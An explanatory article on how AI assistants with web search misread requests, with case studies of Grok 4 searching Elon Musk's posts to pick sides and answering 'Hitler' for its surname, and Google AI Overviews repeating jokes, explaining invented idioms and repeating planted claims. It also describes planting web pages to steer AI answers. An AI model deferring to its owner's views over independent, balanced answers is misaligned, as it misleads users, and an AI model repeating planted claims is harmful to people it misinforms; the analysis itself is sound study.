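# AI assistants with web search that read a request too literally and let the results bias the answer

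## How an assistant with web search gets from a request to an answer

A search-augmented assistant is a chat assistant whose language model can call a web search tool and read the results before it answers. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot can all do this. The user types a request and gets a few paragraphs with links to web pages. Search lets the model answer questions about events after its training ended, and usually makes those answers more accurate. It can also introduce errors, because a model that misjudges what the user wants will search for the wrong thing, and the results will then shape its answer.

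An assistant with web search draws on stored knowledge and retrieved material. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without searching. Retrieved material is everything the search tool returns: page titles, snippets (the short extracts in a list of results) and the text of any pages the model opens. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends its search tool to customers who want "a grounded, citable source rather than a recollection". A recollection may be out of date, or thin on obscure subjects, but a citable source is useful only if the assistant looked for the right thing.

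### The path, step by step

The model first reads the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before anything the user types), the conversation so far and the new request.

The assistant then decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, lists what triggers a search: recent events, current prices and scores, organisations or people whose details may have changed, and any explicit request to look something up. Claude answers directly when a request involves settled facts, mathematics, creative writing or a greeting. Developers can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. Google's Gemini model likewise determines whether a search can improve the answer. Google explained that an older version of the service gave each prompt a prediction score and drew on search for the answer only if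 the score reached a threshold, which developers could adjust.

Nearly all of these criteria concern the subject of the request, such as whether it is about share prices or sonnets. They do not establish what the person is trying to find out, which becomes important at the next step, when the model writes a search query (the words it sends to the search tool).

An assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. In Google's example, "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner", which keeps the full meaning. Microsoft says Copilot also turns the user's prompt into a short query for its Bing search engine. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives an example in which a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer, and ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The researcher mentioned neither immunotherapy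 nor a year. Both additions are sensible, but they are guesses about what the researcher meant, and they will affect the results. ChatGPT may also use information from outside the request. When a user asks for nearby restaurants, it can add the user's city, which it infers from the IP address, and if it has a saved memory that the user is vegan, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Adding "vegan" would usually suit this user, but perhaps not when the user is booking a table for visiting parents.

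The search tool then returns its results. With Anthropic's tool, each result includes a web address, a title, some content and the date the site was last updated. The basic version loads every result into the context window, the text the model works from when it writes. The user's request is in the same window. Labels separate it from the search results, but the model processes everything as one text, and the request is often a tiny part of it. In Anthropic's worked example, which asks for the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon, a single search goes with an input of 6,039 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The question can hardly account for more than about ten of them, and most of the rest is presumably search results and the tool's own definitions. Anthropic acknowledges that much of what basic search loads can be irrelevant. In newer versions, the model can write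 and run code that filters the results before they reach the window.

Because web pages share the context window with the user's request, the model could follow orders contained in a page. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes an early OpenAI rule that its models must treat any instructions inside tool outputs as information. The rule guards against a web page that tries to take over the assistant, but it doesn't settle the harder question of how far the model should believe the page's claims.

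The model may then open pages. OpenAI's reasoning models can search, open a page, and find a passage within a page. In the version of the tool on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, only Deep Research, a mode for longer investigations, can open pages and find passages in them, so an ordinary search there ends with whatever the search action returned. The model can also repeat the cycle. According to Anthropic, a single-fact question takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. The model words later queries after reading the earlier results, so if the first query pointed the wrong way, the follow-ups will tend to go further in the same direction. In the CCR8 example, ChatGPT's follow-up might be "CHS-114 conference 2025", a search about one drug.

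Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. In Google's format, each citation links a passage of the answer to a web address. Anthropic's citations include up to 150 characters of the cited page. According to OpenAI, a model often consults more sources than it cites, so the reader often sees only some of the sources it used.

### Wording and purpose

Literal reading means acting on the wording of a request when it doesn't match the user's purpose. Suppose a woman owns a 1930s house with a failing gas boiler. She types, "What problems do people have with heat pumps in old houses?" She asks only about problems, but she is trying to decide whether to buy a heat pump.

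An assistant that takes the request literally searches for "heat pump problems old houses". The results are a forum thread by a furious owner, a blog post from a firm that installs gas boilers, and a local news story about a family with a cold living room. The model lists six problems from these pages, each with a citation, and adds that heat pumps are generally a poor choice for older homes. The six problems may all be real, but the general conclusion is biased because the query returned almost nothing but complaints. Contented owners seldom write pages that match the word "problems". The user orders a gas boiler without learning how common the faults are or whether the same houses would have had trouble with a new boiler too.

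A plain list of problems would have been a fair reply to her words, and an assistant can also read too much into a request. Had she been a surveyor compiling known faults, a general buyer's guide would have wasted her time. The assistant therefore has to infer the purpose of a request and be ready to abandon that inference. Developers want assistants to do this. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company intends for its models, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and calls for care about people's "deep interests and intentions". This is an aim, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

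In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) give the best available estimate of how often an assistant needs to judge the purpose of a request. They labelled 3,077 information-seeking requests by hand, trained classifiers on the labels, and ran the classifiers on more than 1.8 million real prompts to chat assistants. About 40% of the prompts sought information. Of those, 60% were "analytical", meaning they called for comparison, advice, prediction or judgement, whereas a "factoid" request needs only one verifiable source. About 37% touched a sensitive domain such as health, money or law. The prompts date from 2023 to 2025, are all in English after filtering, and come from chat assistants in general, with or without search. The averages are rough because the collections differ a good deal. In one, 74% of prompts sought information, while writing tasks made up most of another.

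Still, the split is useful. When a user asks for Shannon's birth date, the wording and the purpose are almost the same, so a model has little room to misread the request. The two can differ far more in analytical requests, which seem to be the majority.

### Requests that are difficult in themselves

In the heat-pump case, the request was fine, but the assistant misread it. Other requests contain a mistake or leave something out, and the right response depends on what is wrong or missing.

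An underspecified request leaves out information, so it fits several purposes or several answers. "What are some good restaurants near me?" doesn't name a place, but ChatGPT can fill that in from the user's location. "Which country provides the best financial aid?", an example from Ceron and colleagues, is harder to resolve because it doesn't say whom the aid is for. The user could be a student asking about grants or someone asking about foreign aid, and the assistant can't find out which from a web page. It can ask a clarifying question about what the user wants, or it can say which reading it chose.

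A request with a false premise assumes something untrue. "How did England win Euro 2024?" is an example, since Spain beat England 2–1 in the final. The user needs a correction more than an explanation. A search query that repeats the premise may well return reports of matches England won earlier in the tournament, and a model that doesn't check who won the final could use them to invent an account of England winning the title.

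Nobody knows the answer to some questions, such as whether a given share will rise next Tuesday. These call for abstention, which means withholding a direct answer and saying instead that the assistant doesn't know, that the question has no answer, or that it needs clarifying.

Search makes misreading a request riskier, because a search tool returns pages that match the query whether or not the request behind it made sense. An empty list of results would at least hint to the model that something was wrong, but the web is so large that few plausible phrases match nothing.

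### Where the error can enter

The path has four points at which an assistant can go wrong.

1. Deciding to search. The model may skip a search it needed, or search when stored knowledge would have served better or when no page could hold the answer. Searching where, or beyond the point at which, search can improve the answer is over-searching.
2. Wording the search query. The model may copy a slanted phrase or a false premise into the search, or guess a missing detail and never mention the guess.
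3. Choosing what to read. The model may stop at snippets, or open the page that best matches the search query when a less obvious one would serve the user better.
4. Weighing what it read. The model may give a joke, an advertisement or an old page the same credit as a reliable report. It may also pass over counter-evidence, retrieved material that contradicts what the user or the model already supposes.

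The heat-pump answer went wrong at the second point and got worse at the fourth. Searching at all was reasonable there.

On the third point, Ceron and colleagues put the same set of factoid requests to three assistants with search switched on. Across the whole set, GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different web domains, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 4,950 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5,844, though the study cannot separate the model's effect from that of the search tool behind it. GPT-5.4 used the fewest domains but had the largest share of informational sources rated highly credible by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publishers, at 77% compared with 63% for Gemini and 67% for Claude. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on quite different sources, depending on which assistant they use.

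### Why a wrong start can look well supported

A citation links a sentence in the answer to a page, but it doesn't show how that page relates to the request. OpenAI advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This helps catch invented facts and misquotation, but all six problems in the heat-pump example would pass the check. The forum thread, for instance, really does describe a noisy compressor. To notice the fault, the woman would have to ask what the assistant had searched for and what a different search would have found, and the answer gives her little reason to ask. The links may even reassure her. Ceron and colleagues note earlier research in which people trusted a response more when web search was present.

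The citations, in short, can be accurate for a question nobody asked. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, have a name for the more general fault, with or without search. They call it intent hallucination: an answer that omits part of what the user asked, or misreads it, even if every statement in the answer is true. ("Hallucination" normally refers to a model's invented facts.)

The paper breaks a request q into a set of constraints, C(q), each a single requirement that the answer must meet. Ideally the model answers from exactly that set. Intent hallucination occurs when it works from an altered set, Ĉ(q), in which a constraint is missing or has been replaced by a different one. One example asks for three explorers from Spain who sailed round the world. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, dropped the constraint "from Spain" and named Ferdinand Magellan, who sailed under the Spanish flag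 but came from Portugal. Magellan also died on the way, which the paper doesn't mention. In another example, the user asks for a summary of an article but forgets to attach it, and the model summarises an article it made up.

To measure this, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the constraints from each request and judge whether an answer met each one. The score is the weighted share of constraints met, multiplied by ten, with the heaviest weights on subject, action, place and time. Compared with human grades on 1,000 answers, the score had a mean squared error of 0.50. The error was 4.72 when a model rated from one to ten how well the answer addressed the request, so checking each constraint separately seems to catch problems that an overall rating misses.

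The researchers then tested seven models. On factual questions with several conditions, between 20% and 57% of answers met every constraint. The models did far worse when the researchers removed a document that the task required. A good response would have pointed out the gap, but only 4% to 29% of responses were free of fault, depending on the model and task. Some models made up the missing article. Others did a different task without saying so. For example, when asked to evaluate how well a response answered a question in light of an article, with one of the three missing, they evaluated how well the response summarised the article. This resembles a literal reading, in which the model fluently completes a task close to the one the user set.

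Going by the paper's definition of its measure, ordinary fact-checking would have missed between 30% and 64% of GPT-4o's faulty answers to the factual questions, because those answers were factually accurate. I would not rely on the exact range, because the paper's comments on larger and smaller models do not fit that definition.

The rates date from 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and Hao and colleagues did not test any of the reasoning models that were starting to appear then.

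The models also received their documents directly, without a web search. In an assistant with web search, the altered constraints would go into the search query first, and the returned pages would then match them.

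## Grok 4 in July 2025: questions about itself answered from the web

Grok is the chat assistant of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It can search the web and X (formerly Twitter), the social network that merged with xAI. The company released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and within a week users had found two requests that made the model search for answers no page contained. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "Hitler". It looked up Musk's opinions when they asked whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict.

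Grok 4 displays a summary of its reasoning along with its search queries, so users could see roughly where it went wrong on each request. Both times, it replaced a question about Grok with a question about what other people had written. Hao and colleagues measured this kind of substitution in models without web search, but Grok also searched the web using the altered question and got results.

### "Return your surname and no other text"

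On 13 July Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, posted that Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful $300-a-month version of the model, had replied "Hitler" when he typed "return your surname and no other text". He followed up with a screen recording that showed the same answer in five separate chats, according to the technology news site TechIssuesToday (2025). Another user asked for a first name and got "Adolf". Other people got "Smith", "4" or "none", and a few got "Hitler" from the ordinary Grok 4. Nobody seems to have counted answers across many accounts, so it is unknown how common each answer was.

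A person who asks Grok for its surname probably wants to see how a chatbot handles a question that doesn't apply to it. Grok has no surname, and the right reply is to say so. The prompt banned any other text, but "none" would have been enough. Instead, the model searched the web, as if its surname were published somewhere. xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), is that the model has no surname "so it searches the internet".

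Grok has no surname, so a web search for one could at best find a page confirming that, and hardly anyone would bother to write one. But people do write jokes about Grok, which had called itself "MechaHitler" on X a few days earlier. The name had become a meme, and xAI says the model's searches picked it up.

Users posted about the surname, and Grok's searches found their posts, so its earlier answers began to shape later ones. One screenshot of the model's reasoning, which TechIssuesToday reproduces, contains the line "Recent X posts show Grok 4 Heavy replying 'Hitler' when asked for its surname". The posts accurately reported what Grok had answered but were worthless as evidence of its name. They were also recent, numerous and in agreement, which are qualities a model might reasonably use to select sources.

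### A different fault from the antisemitic posts

The surname answers are easy to confuse with the antisemitic posts Grok's X account had published some days earlier. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, dates those posts to 8 July, the day before Grok 4 came out. In one post Grok claimed that people "with surnames like 'Steinberg'" kept appearing in extreme left-wing activism, and it also praised Hitler.

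xAI traced the posts to a code update that had added instructions to Grok's prompt. As eWeek reported, one described the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others called for it to match the tone and language of the posts it was answering. A misdirected search plays no part in that explanation.

The two incidents are connected because people made the meme from the posts of 8 July, and Grok 4 later found that meme. But removing the offensive instructions could not have stopped the surname answers, because the meme was already on the web and the model would still have searched for a name.

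### "Who do you support"

The best record of the other request comes from the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his blog dated 11 July. He had seen other users' examples and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. His prompt was "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The visible part of what followed went like this:

1. The model noted that the request called for one word. Its reasoning continued, "As Grok, I don't have personal opinions, but I'm built to seek truth."
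2. It observed that the topic was controversial, "so searching for info might help".
3. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
4. It searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". The "from:" operator limits the results to posts by one account.
5. It gave a reason for this: "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence." It added that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer".
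6. It answered "Israel".

The searches had returned ten web pages and 19 posts.

The model could have said at step 1 that it had no personal opinion, which would have been most of a good answer. Every step from the third onwards would make sense if the user had asked what Musk thinks, but the user didn't mention Musk.

Willison called his prompt "an obvious gotcha question", and most people who type it are presumably checking whether the chatbot will take a side, though some may sincerely want a judgement. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggests that people expect opinions from a model that cannot have them, so the model interprets "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leadership supports.

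Grok 4 read the question literally in an unusual way. It took "you support" to refer to a position already on record and searched for that record, but none existed. Musk's posts are excellent evidence of his own views, but no number of them would have revealed Grok's. Although searching could find facts to inform a judgement about the conflict, it could not show whose side Grok was on.

Another user's run of the same prompt produced the opposite answer. A screenshot in Willison's post shows that the model searched X for posts by Grok's own account, found nothing recent on the subject, then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and answered "Palestine". The first run had searched for the owner's views instead. Because language models' answers vary from run to run, two runs cannot prove that the choice of search caused the difference. In both, however, the model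 searched for someone else's answer to pass on.

Changing the pronoun had a large effect. When Willison typed "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok ignored the one-word limit. It ran three web searches and two searches of X, then wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. Its sources included the BBC, Britannica and campaigning sites on both sides. This was a single trial, but it was close to a controlled comparison because the subject and requested format stayed the same when "you" was removed.

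### How often Grok consulted Musk

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, had posted his own example on 10 July. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* reports that 54 of the 64 citations (84%) in Grok's answer to a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views. This figure shows that Musk was the main source for that one answer, but it doesn't measure how far his views changed Grok's conclusion.

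The technology site TechCrunch then asked Grok 4 for its stance on abortion and on immigration to the United States. According to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, the model also searched for Musk's views on these subjects, and its immigration answer included a section about its "alignment with xAI Founder's views". It did not consult Musk's views for harmless questions, such as one about the best type of mango.

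The news agency AFP found that Grok referred to Musk when answering certain questions, but not most. Its most revealing test, described in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, concerned the New York mayoral election. Grok looked at the polls, then checked Musk's posts and noted that his latest ones "don't mention the mayoral election". It still warned that proposals by the Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani, such as a $30 minimum wage, could conflict with "Elon's vision", apparently drawing on information about Musk from its training. Blocking such searches might therefore not fix the misreading, since it persisted when the search returned nothing useful.

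One example fits the pattern less well. When the broadcaster France 24 asked "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok said it would look at Musk's latest posts on the subject, eWeek reported. The question doesn't explicitly ask for Grok's opinion, but Musk runs a rocket company and has talked about settling Mars for years, so almost any assistant might look him up.

### Accident or design

Willison asked Grok for its system prompt, which it readily repeated, and for the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. If xAI had simply ordered Grok to follow him, the order should have been in the system prompt. For controversial subjects, the prompt instructed Grok to use sources that represented all parties, and it included a warning that viewpoints taken from the media were biased.

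His best guess was that the model "knows" it is Grok 4, built by xAI, and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asks for its opinion it often looks up what Musk thinks. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended". Four days later, on 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation. It wrote that the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion, but knows that it comes from xAI, and so searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company".

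The alternative is that somebody at xAI wanted this. Musk had complained about "woke" chatbots and had worked to make Grok different, and an answer with a section on alignment with the founder's views seems unlikely to be an accident. Even if the system prompt didn't order this behaviour, xAI could have produced it in training. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, told The Journal that similar strange behaviour had previously come from system prompt changes, but that this one "seems baked into the core of Grok". He said it wasn't clear to him how that happens.

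The surname answers make the accidental explanation more likely. Grok's surname has nothing to do with Musk, yet the model still looked itself up when it couldn't answer a question about itself. The run that searched for Grok's own posts also supports this explanation, as does the change in behavior when the question used "one" instead of "you". A model trained to be loyal to Musk would have been less likely to do any of these things. The mayoral answer is some evidence against the accidental explanation, because the model kept deferring to Musk after finding that he had said nothing.

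Outsiders could narrow this down with an experiment. They would keep the request and the search tool the same, and change the opening of the system prompt so that the model believed it came from an invented company with an invented owner. If it then searched for the invented owner's views, the habit would be an inference from its supposed identity. If it still went to Musk, training would have given it an attachment to him in particular. (The result would be hard to interpret if the model had learned in training that it was Grok and disregarded the new opening.)

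Even a clean result would not show whether xAI intended the behaviour, because a company can train a habit into a model by accident. Establishing intent would require xAI's training records: the instructions to the people or models that graded Grok's answers, the examples of good answers to political questions, and any internal test that had revealed the Musk searches before the release. xAI had published no system card, the technical document in which AI companies usually describe a new model. The *xAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford research centre, scores the company zero on disclosing what data from its own products goes into training.

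The published prompts are also weaker evidence than they look. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI had blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the history of its published prompts, so these did not always match the prompts the model was given. Grok 4 Heavy, which gave many of the surname answers, reportedly failed to show its prompt when asked, or stopped after printing parts of it, though an interface fault may have been the cause.

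Grok told AFP that it had no instructions to consult Musk. This does not settle whether it was trained to do so, because a model can report the text in its context but cannot reliably inspect how it was trained.

### The repair, in order

xAI's first response came within days of the release. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported on 13 July that the company had updated the system prompt. A developer's comment in it acknowledged that Grok should not form its preferences from public statements by its developers, Musk above all. This was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", the comment explained, and "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

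A third party posted a copy of Grok 4's prompt on GitHub under the title *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025). If the date is right, xAI had by then added a rule for requests about Grok's own "identity, behavior, or preferences". Under this rule, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and the model should "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one". The rule ends with "Avoid searching on X or web in these cases."

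Another new rule in the same copy, relevant to the one-word prompts, allows Grok to ignore the restriction if a subjective political question forces a certain format or a partisan reply. The copy also extends the warning about biased viewpoints from the media to users of X, which on a strict reading includes Musk.

On 15 July xAI published its statement, describing both faults and saying it had "tweaked the prompts" and put the details on GitHub. Willison quoted the line he thought most relevant, which begins "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and excludes the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and past versions of Grok. If a user asks about such preferences, Grok is to "provide your own reasoned perspective".

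Willison also quotes the identity rule, which xAI had put in a separate file to deal with the surname problem. He adds that the company later added "even when asked" to the end of it. Before that change, a user could presumably have got round the rule by telling Grok to search for its own surname.

Later prompts are less well documented. In autumn 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt files had last been updated on 2 September. At the end of May 2026, the latest change was six months old, according to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the project. The prompts for newer versions of Grok are available only as unofficial copies. One for Grok 4.2, from February 2026, still forbids the model to search for or rely on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or past Grok when a user asks for its personal opinion on a contentious political topic that does not require a search. It also tells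 Grok to present the different perspectives on questions of value without favouring one.

Leaked System Prompts' *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), dated 27 April, contains no such rule, but the copy is mostly tool descriptions and may be incomplete. It is therefore weak evidence of whether xAI had fixed the model and no longer needed the rule.

xAI does not appear to have announced that the promised fix to the model arrived. Nor does anyone seem to have published a proper retest, with both requests repeated many times before and after the change. The headline in The Decoder attributes the claim of success to xAI, and the company's own word for what it had done was "mitigated".

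### What a rule in the prompt can and cannot repair

xAI could write a system prompt rule in an afternoon and apply it to every new conversation, while retraining a model takes much longer and may disturb other behaviour. A ban on searching also suits the surname question because it keeps jokes found online out of the context window. It also prevents the model from using reports of its earlier wrong answers as sources for new ones.

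The rule works only if the model recognises that it covers the request, and then follows it. It clearly covers "What is your surname?", but "Should we colonize Mars?" is not obviously a question about Grok's preferences. Grok may also fail to follow the rule. The original prompt already called for sources from all parties on controversial subjects, which should have prevented the worst of the Musk searches, but in Willison's run Grok searched twice for Musk's views and never for anyone else's.

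The new rules could also conflict. "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict" is about Grok's preferences, so Grok should avoid searching, but it is also about a controversial subject, for which a search should cover all sides. The line of 15 July allows a search as long as the answer doesn't come from Musk or xAI. A sensible person could reconcile these rules by looking up the facts and leaving out the owner's opinions, but the prompt leaves that to the model. The exception in the Grok 4.2 copy for topics that require a search looks like an attempt to resolve this.

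A blanket ban can also prevent searches that the assistant needs. Suppose a journalist had asked Grok in August 2025, "Why did you call yourself MechaHitler last month?" Because the question is about Grok's behaviour, the rule would have required the model to answer from its stored knowledge, which very likely included nothing about July. The answer was on the web, in news reports and xAI's own statements. The copy of 13 July also describes the model's knowledge as "continuously updated", so the model might not have detected the gap.

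Grok's deference to Musk is hardest to repair when it happens without a search. Grok's stored knowledge includes a great deal about his opinions, and the mayoral answer suggests that it could apply them when his posts were no help. An instruction to rely on "independent analysis" cannot change what the model learned in training. If training did give it a leaning towards Musk, the instruction might only remove the search queries that let users notice. Willison and Howard caught the problem because "from:elonmusk" appeared on the screen. To find the same bias in answers written from stored knowledge, a tester would have to compare Grok's positions with Musk's on many subjects, including some where his views are unusual.

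The prompt's instructions on subscription prices were a better template for the surname rule. They stated that Grok does not know the prices, gave the web page where users could find them, and told Grok not to make anything up. A similar instruction could have stated that Grok has no surname and no personal stake in political disputes, and that it should tell the user so. Grok would then have had a true answer to give, whereas the rule against searching only removed a source of false ones.

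## Google's AI Overviews: jokes and invented sayings taken at face value

xAI could tell Grok not to search when a question was about Grok itself. Google has no such option with AI Overviews, the summaries that a Gemini model writes at the top of a page of search results. People type these requests into a search engine, so the search always runs. Google can only choose which pages the model uses and whether to show a summary at all. In 2024 and 2025 it showed summaries for some requests that no serious page answered, and they repeated jokes or explained sayings that didn't exist.

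### Rocks and glue

Google released AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and users quickly began sharing strange answers. Fortune (2024) quoted several. One overview stated that "eating the right rocks can be good for you" because of the minerals in them. Another recommended running with scissors as cardio exercise. A third suggested stirring a little "non-toxic glue" into pizza sauce so that the cheese wouldn't slide off.

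Google's head of search, Liz Reid, responded in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. She accepted that the answers about rocks and glue were real but wrote that many other screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

Practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and hardly any page discusses the question seriously. The overview linked to a copy of a satirical article, apparently from The Onion, on the website of a company that makes geological software. A reader who finds the article on The Onion knows it is a joke, but the company's site lacks that clue and may even have looked like a good source on rocks.

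The suggestion to put glue on pizza came from a joke on a discussion forum. According to MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results*, some of the odd answers came from spoof comments written a decade earlier. Unlike the request about rocks, this one was sensible. Cheese does slide off pizza, and plenty of cooks have written about it, so a shortage of good pages can't be the whole explanation. Forum threads often match such requests closely because somebody once asked the same thing, but the replies can be useful or joking.

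### What Google blamed and what it changed

Reid wrote that overviews don't rely on training data alone, because Google designed them to show only information that top search results support. She concluded that they generally don't make things up as other language models might. When they are wrong, it is usually because the system misread the request, misread a nuance of language on a web page, or had too little good information.

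Google had made more than a dozen technical changes, and the post gave a sample:

- better detection of nonsensical requests, which should not get an overview
- less use of satire and humour
- less use of user-generated content where it could mislead
- restrictions on overviews for the kinds of request where they were not proving helpful
- further limits on when overviews appear for health topics

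Most of these changes withhold the summary instead of improving how well the model evaluates a page. Withholding it is a reasonable way to stop an embarrassing answer quickly, but the system still has to detect nonsensical requests.

The post offered little evidence of how common the errors were. Google claimed that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, its older feature that highlights an extract from a web page, but gave no accuracy rate for either. It also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in seven million distinct requests that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material and doesn't measure how often overviews were wrong.

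### "You can't lick a badger twice"

In April 2025, users found that they could type any sentence into Google, add the word "meaning", and get an explanation of it as a well-known saying. Greg Jenner, who publicised this on Bluesky, tried "you can't lick a badger twice", a phrase he had made up. According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview's answer was that you can't trick or deceive someone a second time after they have been tricked once.

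Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) repeated the test with other invented phrases and got equally confident explanations. The overview explained the saying even though the same results page carried a notice that Google had found no results for the exact phrase.

The badger answer is a rather good interpretation. "Lick" can mean "beat", and the sentence has the shape of a proverb about learning from experience. But a person who adds "meaning" to a phrase has usually heard it somewhere and assumes that other people use it. That assumption was false here, but the overview treated it as true, which would leave someone learning English with an idiom nobody uses. A better answer would have been that Google could find no such saying, perhaps followed by a guess at what the speaker meant.

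Google told Android Authority that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for "the most relevant results based on the limited web content available", and that an overview sometimes appears too "in an effort to provide helpful context". The company repeated that overviews show information backed by top web results, and said it had introduced improvements to limit them where little relevant material exists. It had announced much the same fix a year earlier, but an overview still appeared for the invented badger saying.

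### How the nearest match becomes the answer

A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the words typed, so some page comes first even when every page is a poor match. A person scanning the results can see that none of the titles mentions licking a badger. A model that has to summarize those pages may treat the top one as the answer unless it checks whether the page covers the subject.

For *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, the news outlet SAN searched for "milk the thunder meaning" and got an overview that cited an article on odd English phrases. The article didn't contain "milk the thunder", but it explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" in separate entries, so each half of the invented phrase matched a different real one. When SAN repeated the search later, the overview cited entirely different sources.

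The rocks answer accurately repeated a false claim from a joke article, but the thunder answer cited a page for a meaning that the page didn't give. The thunder error seems to conflict with Google's assurance that overviews show only what top results support.

Checking an overview against its citations can catch unsupported claims, but not jokes repeated accurately from a source. WashU (2026), the news service of Washington University in St. Louis, describes an audit in which researchers ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. They split the resulting overviews into 98,020 verifiable claims and compared each with the cited pages. About 11% lacked support or contradicted their sources. The advice to eat rocks would presumably have counted as supported, since the source did recommend it.

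The same audit found that nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. People who ask a full question probably want an explanation more often, but foolish questions can also produce an overview because they are phrased the same way.

A near match can harm the person being searched for. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes an order that a court in Aachen, Germany, issued on 24 September 2026 against AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search. When people searched for why a local chief physician had left his post, AI Mode supplied a serious criminal allegation. The court proceedings it described were real but involved another former professor. The court acted before hearing from Google, which can still challenge the order, but the court's records confirmed the mix-up. As with "milk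 the thunder", Google's AI treated pages that matched part of the request as if they matched all of it.

### Data voids

Google calls the rocks case a "data void", meaning a subject on which little high-quality material exists. In the extreme case, a single page can determine the answer. Most subjects have enough pages for the model to compare a joke or a lie with better accounts, but a data void does not.

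In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain ran a test by posting an article on his own little-visited website claiming that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic showed a flat line. Almost nobody had searched for it, so one page could easily dominate the subject.

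Germain had also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. His interviewer looked them up during the conversation, and the overview described two of them by name. By then, Google had told him it knew about the problem and was working on it.

A Business Insider reporter tried to take the hot-dog title with her own article and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages mentioned his claim by then, including his BBC article, which made clear that it was false. If he is right, the BBC article helped support the claim even though it debunked it. Grok had a similar problem when its searches picked up posts reporting its earlier surname answers.

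The test was designed to be harmless, and one success can't show how often such claims get through. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the BBC also found the tactic in material on medical supplements and retirement finances. Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though the company says the new wording clarifies rules it already enforced. A spam rule doesn't help with satire, which isn't meant to manipulate anyone.

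A void can also depend on the words a person chooses. *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, describes a study of overviews collected over a week in January 2026. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology made some requests in general terms and others in words that a believer in a conspiracy theory might use. Overviews mostly rejected the older theory that aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to alter the weather. Wording mattered more for "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists regard as a plan for surveillance, and some overviews included claims about tracking and controlling residents. Google replied that overviews, like ordinary search, try to match web content to the words used. The newer theory may have fewer rebuttals online, but two topics are too few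 to be sure.

### How overviews choose and phrase their material

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary requests in *Answer Bubbles*. They took 11,000 real Google searches from a public collection, 1,000 in each of 11 subject areas, and compared Google's overviews with its ordinary results and with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without web search.

Google showed an overview for 57.8% of these requests. The 100 websites that overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the 100 that ordinary results cited most. GPT-4o-mini's searches overlapped with either Google list by only about a quarter. Only 0.1% of its citations went to social media or forums, compared with 8.5% of the overviews' citations. Every system cited Wikipedia more than any other site.

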